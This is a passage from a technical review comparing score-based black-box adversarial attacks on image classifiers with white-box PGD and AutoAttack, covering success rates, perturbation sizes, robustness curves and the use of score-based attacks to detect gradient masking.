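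| The i-th largest equal to 1/i | 12.5 | 29 |

The small eigenvalues matter because there are so many of them. In the second row, they account for more than 99% of T.

For a quadratic whose smallest eigenvalue is κ > 0, Yue and colleagues show that Nesterov's random-direction method needs on the order of (ED₁/κ) log(1/τ) queries to get within τ of the minimum, compared with (dL/κ) log(1/τ) in Nesterov's own analysis. Their accelerated method depends on the sum of the square roots of the eigenvalues, which falls more slowly than ED₁. For the third spectrum, that sum is about 1,515, so the saving over d is a factor of about 100, compared with 6,000 for ED₁. These results are consistent with the lower bounds, because the hard functions behind those bounds can curve strongly in many directions.

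It is less clear how much of this applies to attacks. For general functions with smoothly changing curvature, a term proportional to d remains. In the convex case, it is of order d/τ^(2/7), compared with d/√τ for Nesterov's accelerated method, so at τ = 0.01 the saving is at most a factor of about 2.7, ignoring constants and logarithms. The rapidly falling spectra that Yue and colleagues plot come from a least-squares model and a small neural network on MNIST, and they describe curvature with respect to the models' weights, not the pixels an attacker changes.

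The perturbation budget is a more basic obstacle than curvature. An exactly linear margin has no curvature, so its effective dimension is zero, and without a budget the attacker could cross the boundary by following one random direction far enough. With an ℓ2 budget ε and a boundary at distance ρ, the attacker still needs about d(ρ/ε)² random directions, because noise in the steps uses up the budget even without curvature. Tiles, memory and surrogates address this directly by putting more of each step along the gradient.

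### Defended and adversarially trained models

Yan, Guo and Zhang attacked an Inception v3 trained with ensemble adversarial training, in which a model learns from one-step adversarial examples computed on several other models. They used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and reference models with ordinary training. The table compares mean queries per success on the adversarially trained model with those on an ordinary Inception v3, with failure rates in brackets.

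| Attack | Ordinary model | Ensemble adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,427 (19.3%) | 1,445 (30.5%) |
| Bandit with tiles | 887 (4.2%) | 931 (3.2%) |
| Reference-model gradients | 462 (1.1%) | 607 (2.6%) |

The spatial and temporal regularities remained almost intact. The overlap between models weakened but still saved queries. The bandit attack failed less often on the adversarially trained model than on the ordinary one, so this kind of training made the model little harder to fool with queries. PGD training moves the decision boundary much further, but none of these experiments used a PGD-trained model. Attacks on such models should need more steps, and surrogate gradients would probably help less, because they become less useful as an attack proceeds.

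Results are similar for defences that filter the input. Cheng, Dong and colleagues attacked a guided denoiser, which tries to remove perturbations before classification. Tiling the random directions raised their success rate from 50.3% to 83.7%, while a surrogate gradient alone raised it only to 51.4%. Tiled perturbations may survive the filter better because they contain little fine detail.

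## Success rates of score-based attacks and PGD at the same perturbation budget

A comparison between a score-based attack and PGD is fair only if both attack the same model and images, with the same norm and ε. The choice of images can change the result. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested Square Attack twice on Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST model. Robust accuracy was 87.0% with one run per image on 1,000 images, and 88.25% with 50 runs per image on 10,000 images. Extra runs can only lower the accuracy on a given set of images, so the 1,000 images were probably easier to attack.

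### Undefended models

Square Attack first adds vertical stripes one pixel wide, with each colour channel of each stripe set to +ε or −ε at random. Each later query tests a change to one randomly placed square, setting each colour channel to either +ε or −ε across the whole square. The attack keeps the change if the margin falls. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, starting at 5% of the image in the ImageNet tests.

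The table shows failure rates on 1,000 ImageNet images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and a cap of 10,000 queries. Mean queries per success are in brackets.

| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 3.4% (957) | 1.4% (727) | 2.0% (394) |
| SignHunter | 1.0% (471) | 0.1% (129) | 0.3% (95) |
| Square | 0.3% (197) | 0.0% (73) | 0.0% (31) |

Square's median on VGG-16 was one query, so its starting stripes fooled at least half of the images without any feedback from the scores.

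On undefended networks, white-box attacks succeed only slightly more often than score-based attacks at the same perturbation budget. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, 2020) tests PGD and the score-based Square attack on undefended networks for three datasets. PGD with 500 steps reduced accuracy to 0.00% on all three. Square left 0.02% on MNIST, 0.16% on CIFAR-10 and 0.66% on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. These networks can be fooled with a small part of the perturbation budget, so a score-based attack can succeed even when it perturbs the image in a poor direction.

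Nearly every attack succeeds on undefended models, so success rates there are a poor way to tell which attack is better. Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced each square in their Square Attack with the same number of scattered pixels, each with its own random sign. The mean number of queries on ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 401, but the failure rate stayed at 0.0%.

Score-based attacks can fail even on undefended networks when the goal is harder. When the attack had to produce a randomly chosen wrong class on Inception v3, Square still succeeded on every image at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, with a mean of 4,584 queries and a cap of 100,000. With an ℓ2 budget of 5 and a cap of 60,000, it failed on 33.5% of the images, compared with 24.5% for the bandit attack and 25.5% for SimBA-DCT. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran no white-box attack in this test, but one would be expected to succeed almost always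 on an undefended network.

A smaller ε has a similar effect. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested Square with 1,000 queries and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, about a third of 0.05, and reports a 79% success rate on an undefended ResNet-50. Elsewhere, the paper attributes the same figure to a budget of 16/255 and 2,000 queries, so it is unclear which setting produced it.

### AutoAttack's four parts and their order

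For adversarially trained models, the usual white-box baseline is AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020. Its standard version runs four attacks in a fixed order:

1. APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the cross-entropy loss.
2. APGD again, aimed at up to nine wrong classes in turn. Its loss is a margin between logits, divided by the spread of the largest logits so that rescaling the model's outputs has no effect.
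3. FAB, which looks for the nearest point on the decision boundary, aimed at the same classes.
4. Square, with a cap of 5,000 queries.

Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to fool, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all four. This saves a lot of computation without changing the final accuracy, but it means the published breakdown can't be used to compare Square with the gradient attacks.

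In a hypothetical test on 100 images that a model classifies correctly, the three gradient attacks fool 50. Square then attacks the other 50 and fools one, so the breakdown lists one image for Square and the final robust accuracy is 49%. Run separately on all 100 images, Square might fool 40, including 39 that the gradient attacks also fool. The gap between Square and the gradient attacks would then be 10 points, which can't be calculated from the breakdown. If Square ran first, the breakdown would list 40 images for Square and 11 for the gradient attacks, and the final accuracy would still be 49%.

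The breakdown measures how many images only Square can fool, which helps detect gradient masking. Measuring the gap between Square and white-box attacks requires running Square separately on every image, as Sriramanan and colleagues and Djilani and colleagues did.

### Adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10, ImageNet-100 and MNIST

Sriramanan and colleagues attacked networks trained in several ways. PGD training trains the network on adversarial examples generated by PGD. TRADES also penalizes the difference between a model's outputs on clean and attacked images. Their method, Guided Adversarial Training (GAT), computes its training examples with a single gradient step. The networks are ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100 and a small convolutional network on MNIST. The table gives robust accuracy in percent and gaps in percentage points.

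| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Training | PGD, 500 steps | AutoAttack | Square | Square minus PGD | Square minus AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 46.96 | 44.57 | 52.64 | 5.7 | 8.1 |
| | TRADES | 52.16 | 48.75 | 54.87 | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| | GAT | 53.08 | 47.30 | 53.62 | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| ImageNet-100, 8/255 | PGD | 36.56 | 32.98 | 45.50 | 8.9 | 12.5 |
| | TRADES | 37.24 | 31.66 | 40.30 | 3.1 | 8.6 |
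| | GAT | 37.46 | 28.92 | 39.06 | 1.6 | 10.1 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD | 93.98 | 91.81 | 91.99 | −2.0 | 0.2 |
| | TRADES | 93.40 | 92.19 | 92.60 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| | GAT | 94.44 | 90.62 | 91.03 | −3.4 | 0.4 |

Square falls short of AutoAttack by 6 to 8 points on CIFAR-10 and by 9 to 13 on ImageNet-100. The linear model of the margin correctly predicted a wider gap on larger images, but it also predicted no gap on CIFAR-10 once the attacker has about 3,000 queries. Sriramanan and colleagues don't list a query cap with Square's results, so a low cap might explain part of the discrepancy. The rest probably comes from curvature, which the linear model ignores.

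Square beat PGD on all three MNIST models, a reversal that suggests gradient masking. We can infer little about the gradient attacks from Square's small gap to AutoAttack on these models, because AutoAttack includes Square. Another MNIST model, trained with a fast one-step method, had 91.37% accuracy under PGD, 79.66% under Square and 79.02% under AutoAttack. Square probably accounts for most of AutoAttack's advantage over PGD on that model.

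Attacks that estimate gradients do worse than Square. Sriramanan and colleagues also tested SPSA, which estimates the gradient from score differences along random directions. The CIFAR-10 GAT model's accuracy was 56.59% under SPSA, compared with 53.62% under Square and 47.30% under AutoAttack. SPSA ran for 100 steps with 128 samples each, which takes at least 12,800 queries. By the earlier formula, an estimate from 128 random directions on CIFAR-10 typically has a cosine similarity of only 0.2 with the true gradient.

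A score-based attack can also rank defences wrongly. R-FGSM training, an older method, uses a single gradient step from a random starting point. The ImageNet-100 network trained this way kept 41.60% accuracy under Square, more than the TRADES and GAT networks, but only 12.96% under AutoAttack, less than half of what either of them kept. A defender who relied on Square would have chosen one of the weakest models. The 28.6-point gap between the two attacks is the largest in the study.

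### Robust ImageNet models, including vision transformers

Djilani and colleagues tested stronger models from RobustBench, a leaderboard that ranks defended models by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack. They used an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and the same 5,000 ImageNet validation images as RobustBench, and allowed Square 1,000 queries per image. Two of the models are Swin transformers, which process an image as a set of patches instead of sliding filters across it, and two are ConvNeXts, a recent family of convolutional networks. These four large networks had extensive pretraining and data augmentation, while the three ResNets had plain adversarial training.

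Djilani and colleagues report success rates, not robust accuracy. If these rates refer to images that the model classified correctly, one can estimate the gap in robust accuracy. Swin-L has 59.56% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which has a success rate of 25.98%, so the model's clean accuracy is about 59.56/0.7402 = 80.5%. Square's success rate of 8.65% would lower that to about 73.5%, which is 14 points above the accuracy under AutoAttack.

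| Model | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | AutoAttack success | Square success | Gap in success rate | Estimated gap in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 25.32% | 50.53% | 20.58% | 30.0 | 15 |
| ResNet-50 | 34.96% | 43.84% | 16.05% | 27.8 | 17 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 38.14% | 42.87% | 15.09% | 27.8 | 19 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 55.82% | 28.01% | 8.90% | 19.1 | 15 |
| Swin-B | 56.16% | 27.14% | 8.71% | 18.4 | 14 |
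| ConvNeXt-L | 58.48% | 25.95% | 8.56% | 17.4 | 14 |
| Swin-L | 59.56% | 25.98% | 8.65% | 17.3 | 14 |

The gap in success rate between AutoAttack and Square is smaller on the more robust models, but only because AutoAttack succeeds less often on them. Square succeeds 41% as often as AutoAttack on ResNet-18 but only about a third as often on the four large networks.

Square succeeds about a third as often as a white-box attack, which is far more often than unstructured random directions would. If distances to the decision boundary were spread evenly up to and beyond ε, the linear model predicts that 1,000 random directions would succeed only 8% as often as a white-box attack (√(1,000/150,528) ≈ 0.08). Square does about as well as 1,000 random directions would if the images had 9,000 dimensions instead of 150,528.

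Square succeeded almost equally often on the Swin transformers and the ConvNeXt networks, although Andriushchenko and colleagues had justified the square shape with an argument about convolutional networks. Among patches of a given area, a square completely covers the most filter positions, so it can change the first layer's output at the most places. Squares probably also benefit from the similarity of neighbouring gradient entries, on both kinds of model.

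Other black-box attacks did worse. SignFlip, which uses only the predicted labels, succeeded on 1.3% to 1.7% of images on the four large networks with the same 1,000 queries. TREMBA is a score-based attack that trains a generator network on ordinary surrogate models, then estimates gradients with respect to the generator's input, which has far fewer dimensions than the image. It used about 4,000 queries per image and succeeded on 89.56% of images against the undefended ResNet-50, but on 3.56% against the adversarially trained one and 1.25% against Swin-L.

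### How the gap changes with the query cap

The next table compares results at very different query caps, because no study here runs one score-based attack against one robust model at many caps. The fourth column divides the cap by the input dimension d, because the theory measures queries relative to d. Accuracies are in percent, and those marked ≈ are estimated from success rates.

| Model and ℓ∞ budget | Score-based attack | Query cap | Queries per input value | Score-based accuracy | White-box accuracy | Gap in points |
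|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD training, 0.3 | Square | 1,000,000 | 1,276 | 88.25 | 88.13 | 0.1 |
| MNIST, TRADES, 0.3 | Square | 1,000,000 | 1,276 | 92.58 | 92.57 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD training, 8/255 | SignHunter | 5,000 | 1.6 | 47.16 | 45.71 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10, GAT, 8/255 | SPSA | at least 12,800 | at least 4.2 | 56.59 | 47.30 | 9.3 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, 4/255 | Square | 1,000 | 0.007 | ≈ 52 | 34.96 | ≈ 17 |
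| ImageNet Swin-L, 4/255 | Square | 1,000 | 0.007 | ≈ 74 | 59.56 | ≈ 14 |

The gap nearly closes on MNIST, where Square had 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each. It is widest on ImageNet, where the attack had fewer than one query per hundred input values. The choice of attack also matters, since SPSA used more queries than SignHunter but ended much further from its baseline. The baselines differ too. SignHunter was compared with PGD, which left about 2.4 points more accuracy than AutoAttack on Sriramanan and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model, so SignHunter's true gap is probably nearer 4 points than 1.5.

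TREMBA provides some evidence of how a single attack's success rate changes with the query cap. At ε = 4/255 on the adversarially trained ResNet-50, four times as many queries raised its success rate only from 3.56% to 5.24%. At ε = 16/255, doubling the queries raised it from 32.67% to 37.79% on the ResNet-50 and from 16.41% to 20.46% on Swin-L. Djilani and colleagues call the effect of more queries negligible, which understates a gain of 4 or 5 points, though the gain is slow. If distances are evenly spread, the linear model predicts that four times as many queries would double the success rate, but TREMBA's rose by less than half at ε = 4/255. TREMBA searches only perturbations that its generator can produce, and the generator learned from undefended networks.

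Score-based attacks that succeed on a robust model tend to do so early. In the 1,000-image MNIST test, successful attacks needed a median of 52 queries and a mean of 299, so a much larger query cap would have added few successes to a single run. Square compresses its schedule to fit the cap, so its squares shrink ten times sooner in a run capped at 1,000 queries than in one capped at 10,000. The first 1,000 queries of the longer run therefore don't give the success rate at the lower cap.

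In principle, a score-based attacker with enough queries and precise enough scores can always match PGD by copying its steps with central differences, though this takes the very large number of queries calculated earlier. Square has no such guarantee. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a variant of it reaches a point with a small gradient, whose norm falls in proportion to 1/√T after T queries. Like the earlier guarantees for nonconvex functions, this one leaves out the perturbation budget and does not ensure a misclassification.

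### Weak PGD baselines and unequal budgets

The gap between score-based attacks and PGD can look small because PGD is performing badly. On the CIFAR-10 GAT model, Square came within 0.5 points of PGD, but AutoAttack was 6.3 points ahead of Square. Running PGD for longer hardly helps. The model's accuracy was 53.13% after 20 steps, 53.08% after 500 and 53.04% after 1,000. In a separate test on 1,000 images, 1,000 restarts of 50 steps lowered accuracy from 53.20% to 52.10%.

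Sriramanan and colleagues attribute this weakness to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient at the start may point towards a class that lies out of reach within ε. PGD then continues towards that class and misses a nearer one. Their attack, GAMA, uses the margin between probabilities instead, and adds a term that rewards any large change in the model's output:

−p_y(x′) + max over k ≠ y of p_k(x′) + λ‖p(x′) − p(x)‖²,

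where p(x) is the vector of class probabilities for the original image and p(x′) the one for the perturbed image. The weight λ falls from 50 to 0 over the first 25 steps, so the extra term affects only the initial direction. With 100 steps, GAMA left the GAT model 47.76%, about 5 points less than 500 steps of PGD. On a wide residual network trained with TRADES, switching PGD from cross-entropy to the margin between probabilities lowered accuracy from 55.61% to 53.94%, and the full GAMA attack reached 53.29%.

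Square minimizes a margin loss and ordinary PGD does not, so a comparison between them reflects the difference in loss as well as the difference in gradient access. PGD's weakness also varies between models. Across ten defended CIFAR-10 models, the strongest attack that Sriramanan and colleagues tested left between 2.3 and 6.1 points less accuracy than 100 steps of PGD. Square's lead over white-box attacks can also disappear when those attacks improve. When Andriushchenko and colleagues published, Square had reduced the TRADES MNIST model's accuracy to 92.58%, compared with 93.33% for the best white-box attack. GAMA, a white-box attack, later reduced it to 92.57% with 1,000 restarts.

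AutoAttack is not necessarily the strongest baseline. GAMA alone reduced the PGD-trained ImageNet-100 model's accuracy to 32.24%, compared with 32.98% for AutoAttack. The gap between score-based attacks and today's best white-box attack may therefore be an underestimate.

Djilani and colleagues object that recent black-box attacks are still mostly tested on undefended models, often small ones, with large values of ε. TREMBA fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on 99.84% of images at ε = 16/255, but an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on only 3.56% at ε = 4/255. Reporting only the first figure would give a very misleading impression of the attack.

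A comparison can be distorted just as much when the attacks have different information about the target. Suya and colleagues found that papers often compare a new attack with older ones that have less information. When they gave one of these older attacks the same surrogate models as its rival, the published ranking reversed. Surrogates also help against robust models if the surrogates are robust themselves. BASES, which combines the gradients of several surrogates and adjusts their weights using the target's scores, succeeded on 1.26% of images against Swin-L with ordinary surrogates. With robust models among the surrogates, including the smaller Swin-B, it succeeded on 12.55%, compared with 8.65% for Square. Swin-B is so similar to Swin-L that an attacker who has it already has some of the information that white-box access would provide.

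Suya and colleagues also recommend comparing attacks that run on the attacker's own machine by running time instead of iteration count. By that measure, Square compares even less favorably with the gradient attacks than it does on accuracy alone. A 100-step PGD run takes about as much computation as 200 queries, so a 10,000-query Square run takes about 50 times as much.

A mistake in selecting the test images can also make a baseline look weak. The public code for the bandit attack checked which images the network classified correctly without rescaling the pixel values as in training, so the attack ran on the wrong images. When Andriushchenko and colleagues corrected the error, the attack's failure rate on VGG-16 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 fell from 8.4% to 2.0%.

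## How much larger score-based perturbations are than white-box ones

A success rate at a fixed perturbation budget measures only whether an attack fooled each image within that budget. If an attack needs a perturbation of 8.1/255 on one image and 80/255 on another, both count as failures at ε = 8/255. Comparing the minimum perturbations that attacks find shows the difference.

### Robustness curves

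Let sᵢ be the size of the smallest successful perturbation that an attack finds for image i, with sᵢ = 0 if the model already misclassifies the image. The robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of images with sᵢ > ε. Plotting it against ε gives a robustness curve, which falls to 50% at the median size. The area under the curve equals the mean size, because each of the N images adds a strip of height 1/N and length sᵢ. An attack can only overestimate the true minimum, so running more attacks and keeping the smallest size for each image can only lower the curve.

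Some attacks minimize the perturbation size directly, while PGD and Square Attack search within a fixed budget. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) obtained sizes from fixed-budget attacks by a binary search on ε for each image. For a score-based attack, narrowing a range of 32/255 down to 0.25/255 takes seven runs, or up to 70,000 queries per image at the usual cap of 10,000 per run. This is probably one reason most papers on score-based attacks report success rates rather than sizes.

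Ranking models at a single budget can also mislead, because their accuracy curves can cross. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, found that their own model was less accurate than the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, but more accurate at 0.35. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at ten ℓ2 budgets, and 17 of the models moved by at least five places across those budgets.

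Dong and colleagues found that the ranking of defences can also change with the number of attack steps, so they added a curve of accuracy against the number of steps or queries. For a score-based attack, the minimum perturbation size always depends on the number of queries allowed.

### Reading the size ratio and the success gap from the same curves

A hypothetical robust model classifies every test image correctly. The perturbations a white-box attack needs to fool it are spread evenly in size from 0 to 16/255 across the images, and a score-based attack needs a perturbation exactly twice as large on each image.

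| ε | Robust accuracy, white-box | Robust accuracy, score-based | Success gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 87.5% | 93.75% | 6.25 |
| 4/255 | 75% | 87.5% | 12.5 |
| 8/255 | 50% | 75% | 25 |
| 16/255 | 0% | 50% | 50 |
| 24/255 | 0% | 25% | 25 |
| 32/255 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The success gap is the vertical distance between the two curves at a given perturbation budget, and here it ranges from 0 to 50 points. The size ratio compares the budgets at which the curves reach the same accuracy. The white-box curve reaches 75% at 4/255 and the score-based curve at 8/255. They reach 50% at 8/255 and 16/255, respectively, so the ratio is 2 at both levels.

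If, on every image, a score-based attack needs a perturbation r times as large as a white-box attack does, the model's accuracy under the score-based attack at ε equals its accuracy under the white-box attack at ε/r. The gap between the two accuracies at ε is therefore the drop in white-box accuracy between ε/r and ε. For example, if white-box attacks on an undefended model never need a perturbation above 0.5/255, a score-based attack could need perturbations 16 times as large and there would still be no gap at 8/255.

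### ZOO and the Carlini and Wagner attack

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, compared sizes by running nearly the same attack with and without gradients. The white-box attack of Carlini and Wagner looks for an image x near the original x₀ that minimizes

‖x − x₀‖² + c · max(m(x), 0),

where m is the margin. A small c favours small changes but may leave the image correctly classified. A large c makes an error more likely but accepts a larger change. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, both attacks tried up to nine values of c. ZOO computes the margin from the probabilities and estimates the gradient by central differences on 128 input values per iteration, which takes 256 queries.

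The table shows success rates, mean ℓ2 perturbation sizes over successful attacks, and ZOO's maximum number of queries for one value of c, calculated from its settings.

| Data and goal | Success, white-box | Success, ZOO | Mean ℓ2, white-box | Mean ℓ2, ZOO | Ratio | ZOO queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, any error | 100% | 100% | 1.481 | 1.496 | 1.01 | 768,000 |
| MNIST, chosen class | 100% | 98.9% | 2.007 | 1.987 | 0.99 | 768,000 |
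| CIFAR-10, any error | 100% | 100% | 0.180 | 0.200 | 1.11 | 256,000 |
| CIFAR-10, chosen class | 100% | 96.8% | 0.380 | 0.399 | 1.05 | 256,000 |
| ImageNet, any error | 100% | 88.9% | 0.373 | 1.199 | 3.21 | 384,000 |

On small images, ZOO nearly matched the white-box attack because it had enough queries to update every input value up to about 490 times on MNIST and 42 times on CIFAR-10. It took longer, averaging 3.43 minutes per image on CIFAR-10 against 0.20 for the white-box attack when any misclassification counted as success. ZOO failed on 1.1% of the attempts, and these were probably hard cases that raised the white-box average, so the ratio of 0.99 doesn't show that ZOO found smaller perturbations.

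The optimizer also affects perturbation size. A version of ZOO that uses estimated curvature to choose its steps needed almost the same number of queries per iteration, but its mean perturbation size on CIFAR-10 was 0.236, 31% larger than the white-box attack's.

On ImageNet, Chen and colleagues restricted ZOO to noise patterns of 32 by 32 pixels, which they enlarged to Inception v3's 299 by 299 input. By the √(d/k) rule, an attack in a random subspace with the same 3,072 dimensions would need about 9.3 times the minimum perturbation. ZOO's ratio of 3.2 is much lower, as one would expect if much of the gradient lies at low spatial frequencies.

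The true ratio is probably above 3.2, because ZOO's average leaves out the 11.1% of images on which it failed. The white-box attack also fixed c at 10, because a search would have been too slow for ZOO, so the white-box perturbations may have been larger than necessary. Even so, a typical evaluation would hardly show this threefold difference, because ZOO's mean perturbation is only a quarter of the ℓ2 budget of 5 common in ImageNet tests.

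In a harder test, Chen and colleagues tried to make the network classify a picture of a bagel as a grand piano, after the low-resolution search had failed on that picture. They raised the resolution of the noise in stages, from 32 to 64 to 128 pixels. ZOO first succeeded after about 3.9 million queries, then used 1.2 million more to shrink the perturbation to an ℓ2 length of 3.4. Without the increase in resolution, it never succeeded. An attack that stops at the first misclassification avoids the queries ZOO used for shrinking, but its perturbations are larger.

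### Later score-based attacks that report size

Later work has focused on reducing queries. Tu, Ting and colleagues (2019) report in *AutoZOOM* that their changes to ZOO cut the mean number of queries by at least 93% on all three datasets, both for a first success and for reaching the same perturbation size. A 93% cut to the 384,000 queries in the ImageNet test would leave about 27,000. But an attack that only matches ZOO's perturbation size on ImageNet still needs about three times the white-box perturbation.

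SimBA's average perturbation on a ResNet-50 was 3.3 times as long as ZOO's on Inception v3, but ZOO used up to 230 times as many queries. The networks and images differ, so this is only a rough indication of how many more queries smaller perturbations need.

### Generative classifiers

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) found in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* that black-box attacks needed larger ℓ∞ perturbations than white-box ones. They tested four generative classifiers (GFZ, GBZ, GFY and GBY), which learn what the images of each class look like and pick the class that best explains the input.

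The black-box attacks behind these sizes transferred PGD examples from a substitute network trained on the target's labels, and did not use scores. Li and colleagues tried five budgets from 0.1 to 0.5 on MNIST and assigned 0.6 to images on which no attack succeeded. The table shows the mean sizes, followed by a separate test at ε = 0.3 that included the score-based attack SPSA.

| Classifier | Mean size, white-box PGD | Mean size, transferred PGD | Ratio | Accuracy at 0.3, white-box PGD | Accuracy at 0.3, SPSA |
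|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFZ | 0.23 | 0.40 | 1.7 | 4.0% | 68.2% |
| GBZ | 0.30 | 0.42 | 1.4 | 29.7% | 79.0% |
| GFY | 0.21 | 0.38 | 1.8 | 2.3% | 55.9% |
| GBY | 0.23 | 0.43 | 1.9 | 7.4% | 71.0% |

SPSA left more than half of the images correctly classified at a perturbation size of 0.3 on all four classifiers, so its median size was above 0.3, while PGD's was below. The table gives no ratio for SPSA, and transferred examples are a doubtful stand-in for score-based ones. Chen and colleagues also transferred examples from a substitute model, and the mean ℓ2 size of these was 2.4 times the white-box size on MNIST and 17 times on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.01 and 1.11 times for the score-based attack ZOO. Part of the difference arose because they deliberately required a larger margin on the substitute.

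On the generative classifiers, however, SPSA did no better than the transferred examples. On GFZ, for example, accuracy at budgets up to 0.3 was 61.9% under the transferred attack and 68.2% under SPSA. The classifiers average over ten random samples for each prediction, and the resulting noise in the scores may have worsened SPSA's gradient estimates.

### How good the white-box reference is

A weak white-box attack makes the size ratio too small, because its perturbations are larger than the true minimum. GBZ is an example. PGD with momentum reduced the mean white-box perturbation size from 0.30 to 0.21, which raises the ratio for transferred PGD from 1.4 to 2.0.

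Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, summarize a comparison of 102 white-box attacks on nine networks. For each network, they build a best-known curve from the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image. They then score each attack by how close its curve comes to this one. In the notation of Scionis and colleagues, who use the same score, it is

(A · ε_max − S) / (A · ε_max − S*),

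where A is the accuracy without an attack, ε_max is the budget at which the best-known curve reaches zero, and S and S* are the areas under the attack's curve and the best-known curve up to ε_max. These areas are mean sizes, with every size above ε_max counted as ε_max.

Suppose A = 1 and S* is a quarter of ε_max. The good and poor library versions of the PGD variant described earlier, which scored 90.9% and 26%, then have mean sizes 1.27 and 3.2 times the best known. A score-based attack with twice the best-known mean size would have a ratio of 1.6 against the good version but 0.62 against the poor one, so a comparison with the poor version would make it seem to beat white-box access.

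Current white-box references are much better than that. Scionis and colleagues ran seven attacks that minimize perturbation size against 30 robust models. One is a version of PGD that starts from a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, then shrinks the search radius after each success and expands it after each failure. They chose combinations of these attacks that use at most 12,000 forward and backward passes per image, and tested them on 13 models that were not used to choose them. The average score was 98.9% for ℓ1 and 99.6% for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. In the example above, a score of 99.6% corresponds to a mean perturbation size 1.2% larger than the best known.

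AutoAttack is a weaker reference than the combination for ℓ2. On one ImageNet model at ε = 3, AutoAttack left 20.3% robust accuracy and the combination left 15.5%. For ℓ∞ at the standard budgets, AutoAttack was slightly stronger, by an average of 0.2 points. The best-known curve could also overestimate robust accuracy, because every attack in the pool uses gradients. Scionis and colleagues warn that the pool doesn't faithfully evaluate models that hide their gradients.

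### Current robust models

No recent study appears to have measured how much larger score-based perturbations are than white-box ones on current robust models. Dong and colleagues came closest, with curves for white-box attacks and four score-based ones, including ZOO and SPSA, but their 16 models date from 2019 or earlier. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) uses the same binary search for white-box attacks, but its black-box tests transfer examples between models. Scionis and colleagues include only white-box attacks, although they note that their method could include black-box ones because it needs only a perturbation size for each image. Djilani and colleagues tested Square Attack on recent models but report success rates at fixed budgets.

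Those success rates give a rough estimate of the size ratio if the ratio is the same for every image and white-box success grows in proportion to ε up to 4/255. Under these assumptions, the ratio equals AutoAttack's success rate divided by Square's, which is between 2.5 and 3.1 on the seven ImageNet models. If success grows faster than proportionally, the ratio is smaller. The success rate of the score-based attack TREMBA on the robust ResNet-50 grew roughly as ε^1.6 between 4/255 and 16/255. If AutoAttack's success grows the same way, the estimated ratio falls to between 1.8 and 2.0.

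With 1,000 queries, Square therefore probably needs perturbations two to three times as large as AutoAttack's on these models. If success grows in proportion to perturbation size, the size ratio is 3.0 on Swin-L and 2.5 on ResNet-18, even though the success gap is smaller on Swin-L.

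## Using score-based attacks to detect gradient masking

A comparison between a score-based attack and PGD is valid only if PGD works on the model. Gradient masking causes PGD to fail because it makes the model's gradients useless to an attacker. Evaluators use score-based attacks to check white-box results because these attacks don't compute the model's gradients.

### How gradients become useless

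Athalye and colleagues describe three ways in which a defence can spoil its own gradients:

- Shattered gradients come from steps that are not differentiable, such as JPEG compression or rounding. A rounded pixel value stays constant as the input changes and then jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere.
- Stochastic gradients come from randomness. One defence resizes each image to a random size and pads it at random before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next.
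- Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long computations. PixelDefend, a defence from 2018, uses a generative model to "purify" each image over many steps before classification. The gradient has to pass back through all of them, and on the way it shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control.

A model can also learn to mask its gradients without any such component. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) trained a network on one-step FGSM examples with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The network classified 71.0% of clean images correctly and 88.5% of images attacked with FGSM at that budget, so the attack made the images easier to classify. PGD reduced its accuracy to 0.0%. On networks like this one, the loss in the direction of the gradient rises sharply very close to the image and then falls again, so a one-step attack jumps past the peak.

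Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking, and caution that these may not cover every case:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not increase the success rate.

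### What a reversed gap proves

Suppose a model classifies 950 of 1,000 test images correctly and PGD fools it on 450 of them, so its reported robust accuracy is 50%. A score-based attack then fools it on 40 of the remaining 500 images. Anyone can verify these 40 adversarial examples by measuring their distance from the originals and running the model on them. The true robust accuracy is therefore at most 46%, and the white-box estimate of 50% was too high.

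This conclusion holds whatever caused PGD to fail. Masking is likely, but the cause may also be too few steps or an unsuitable step size.

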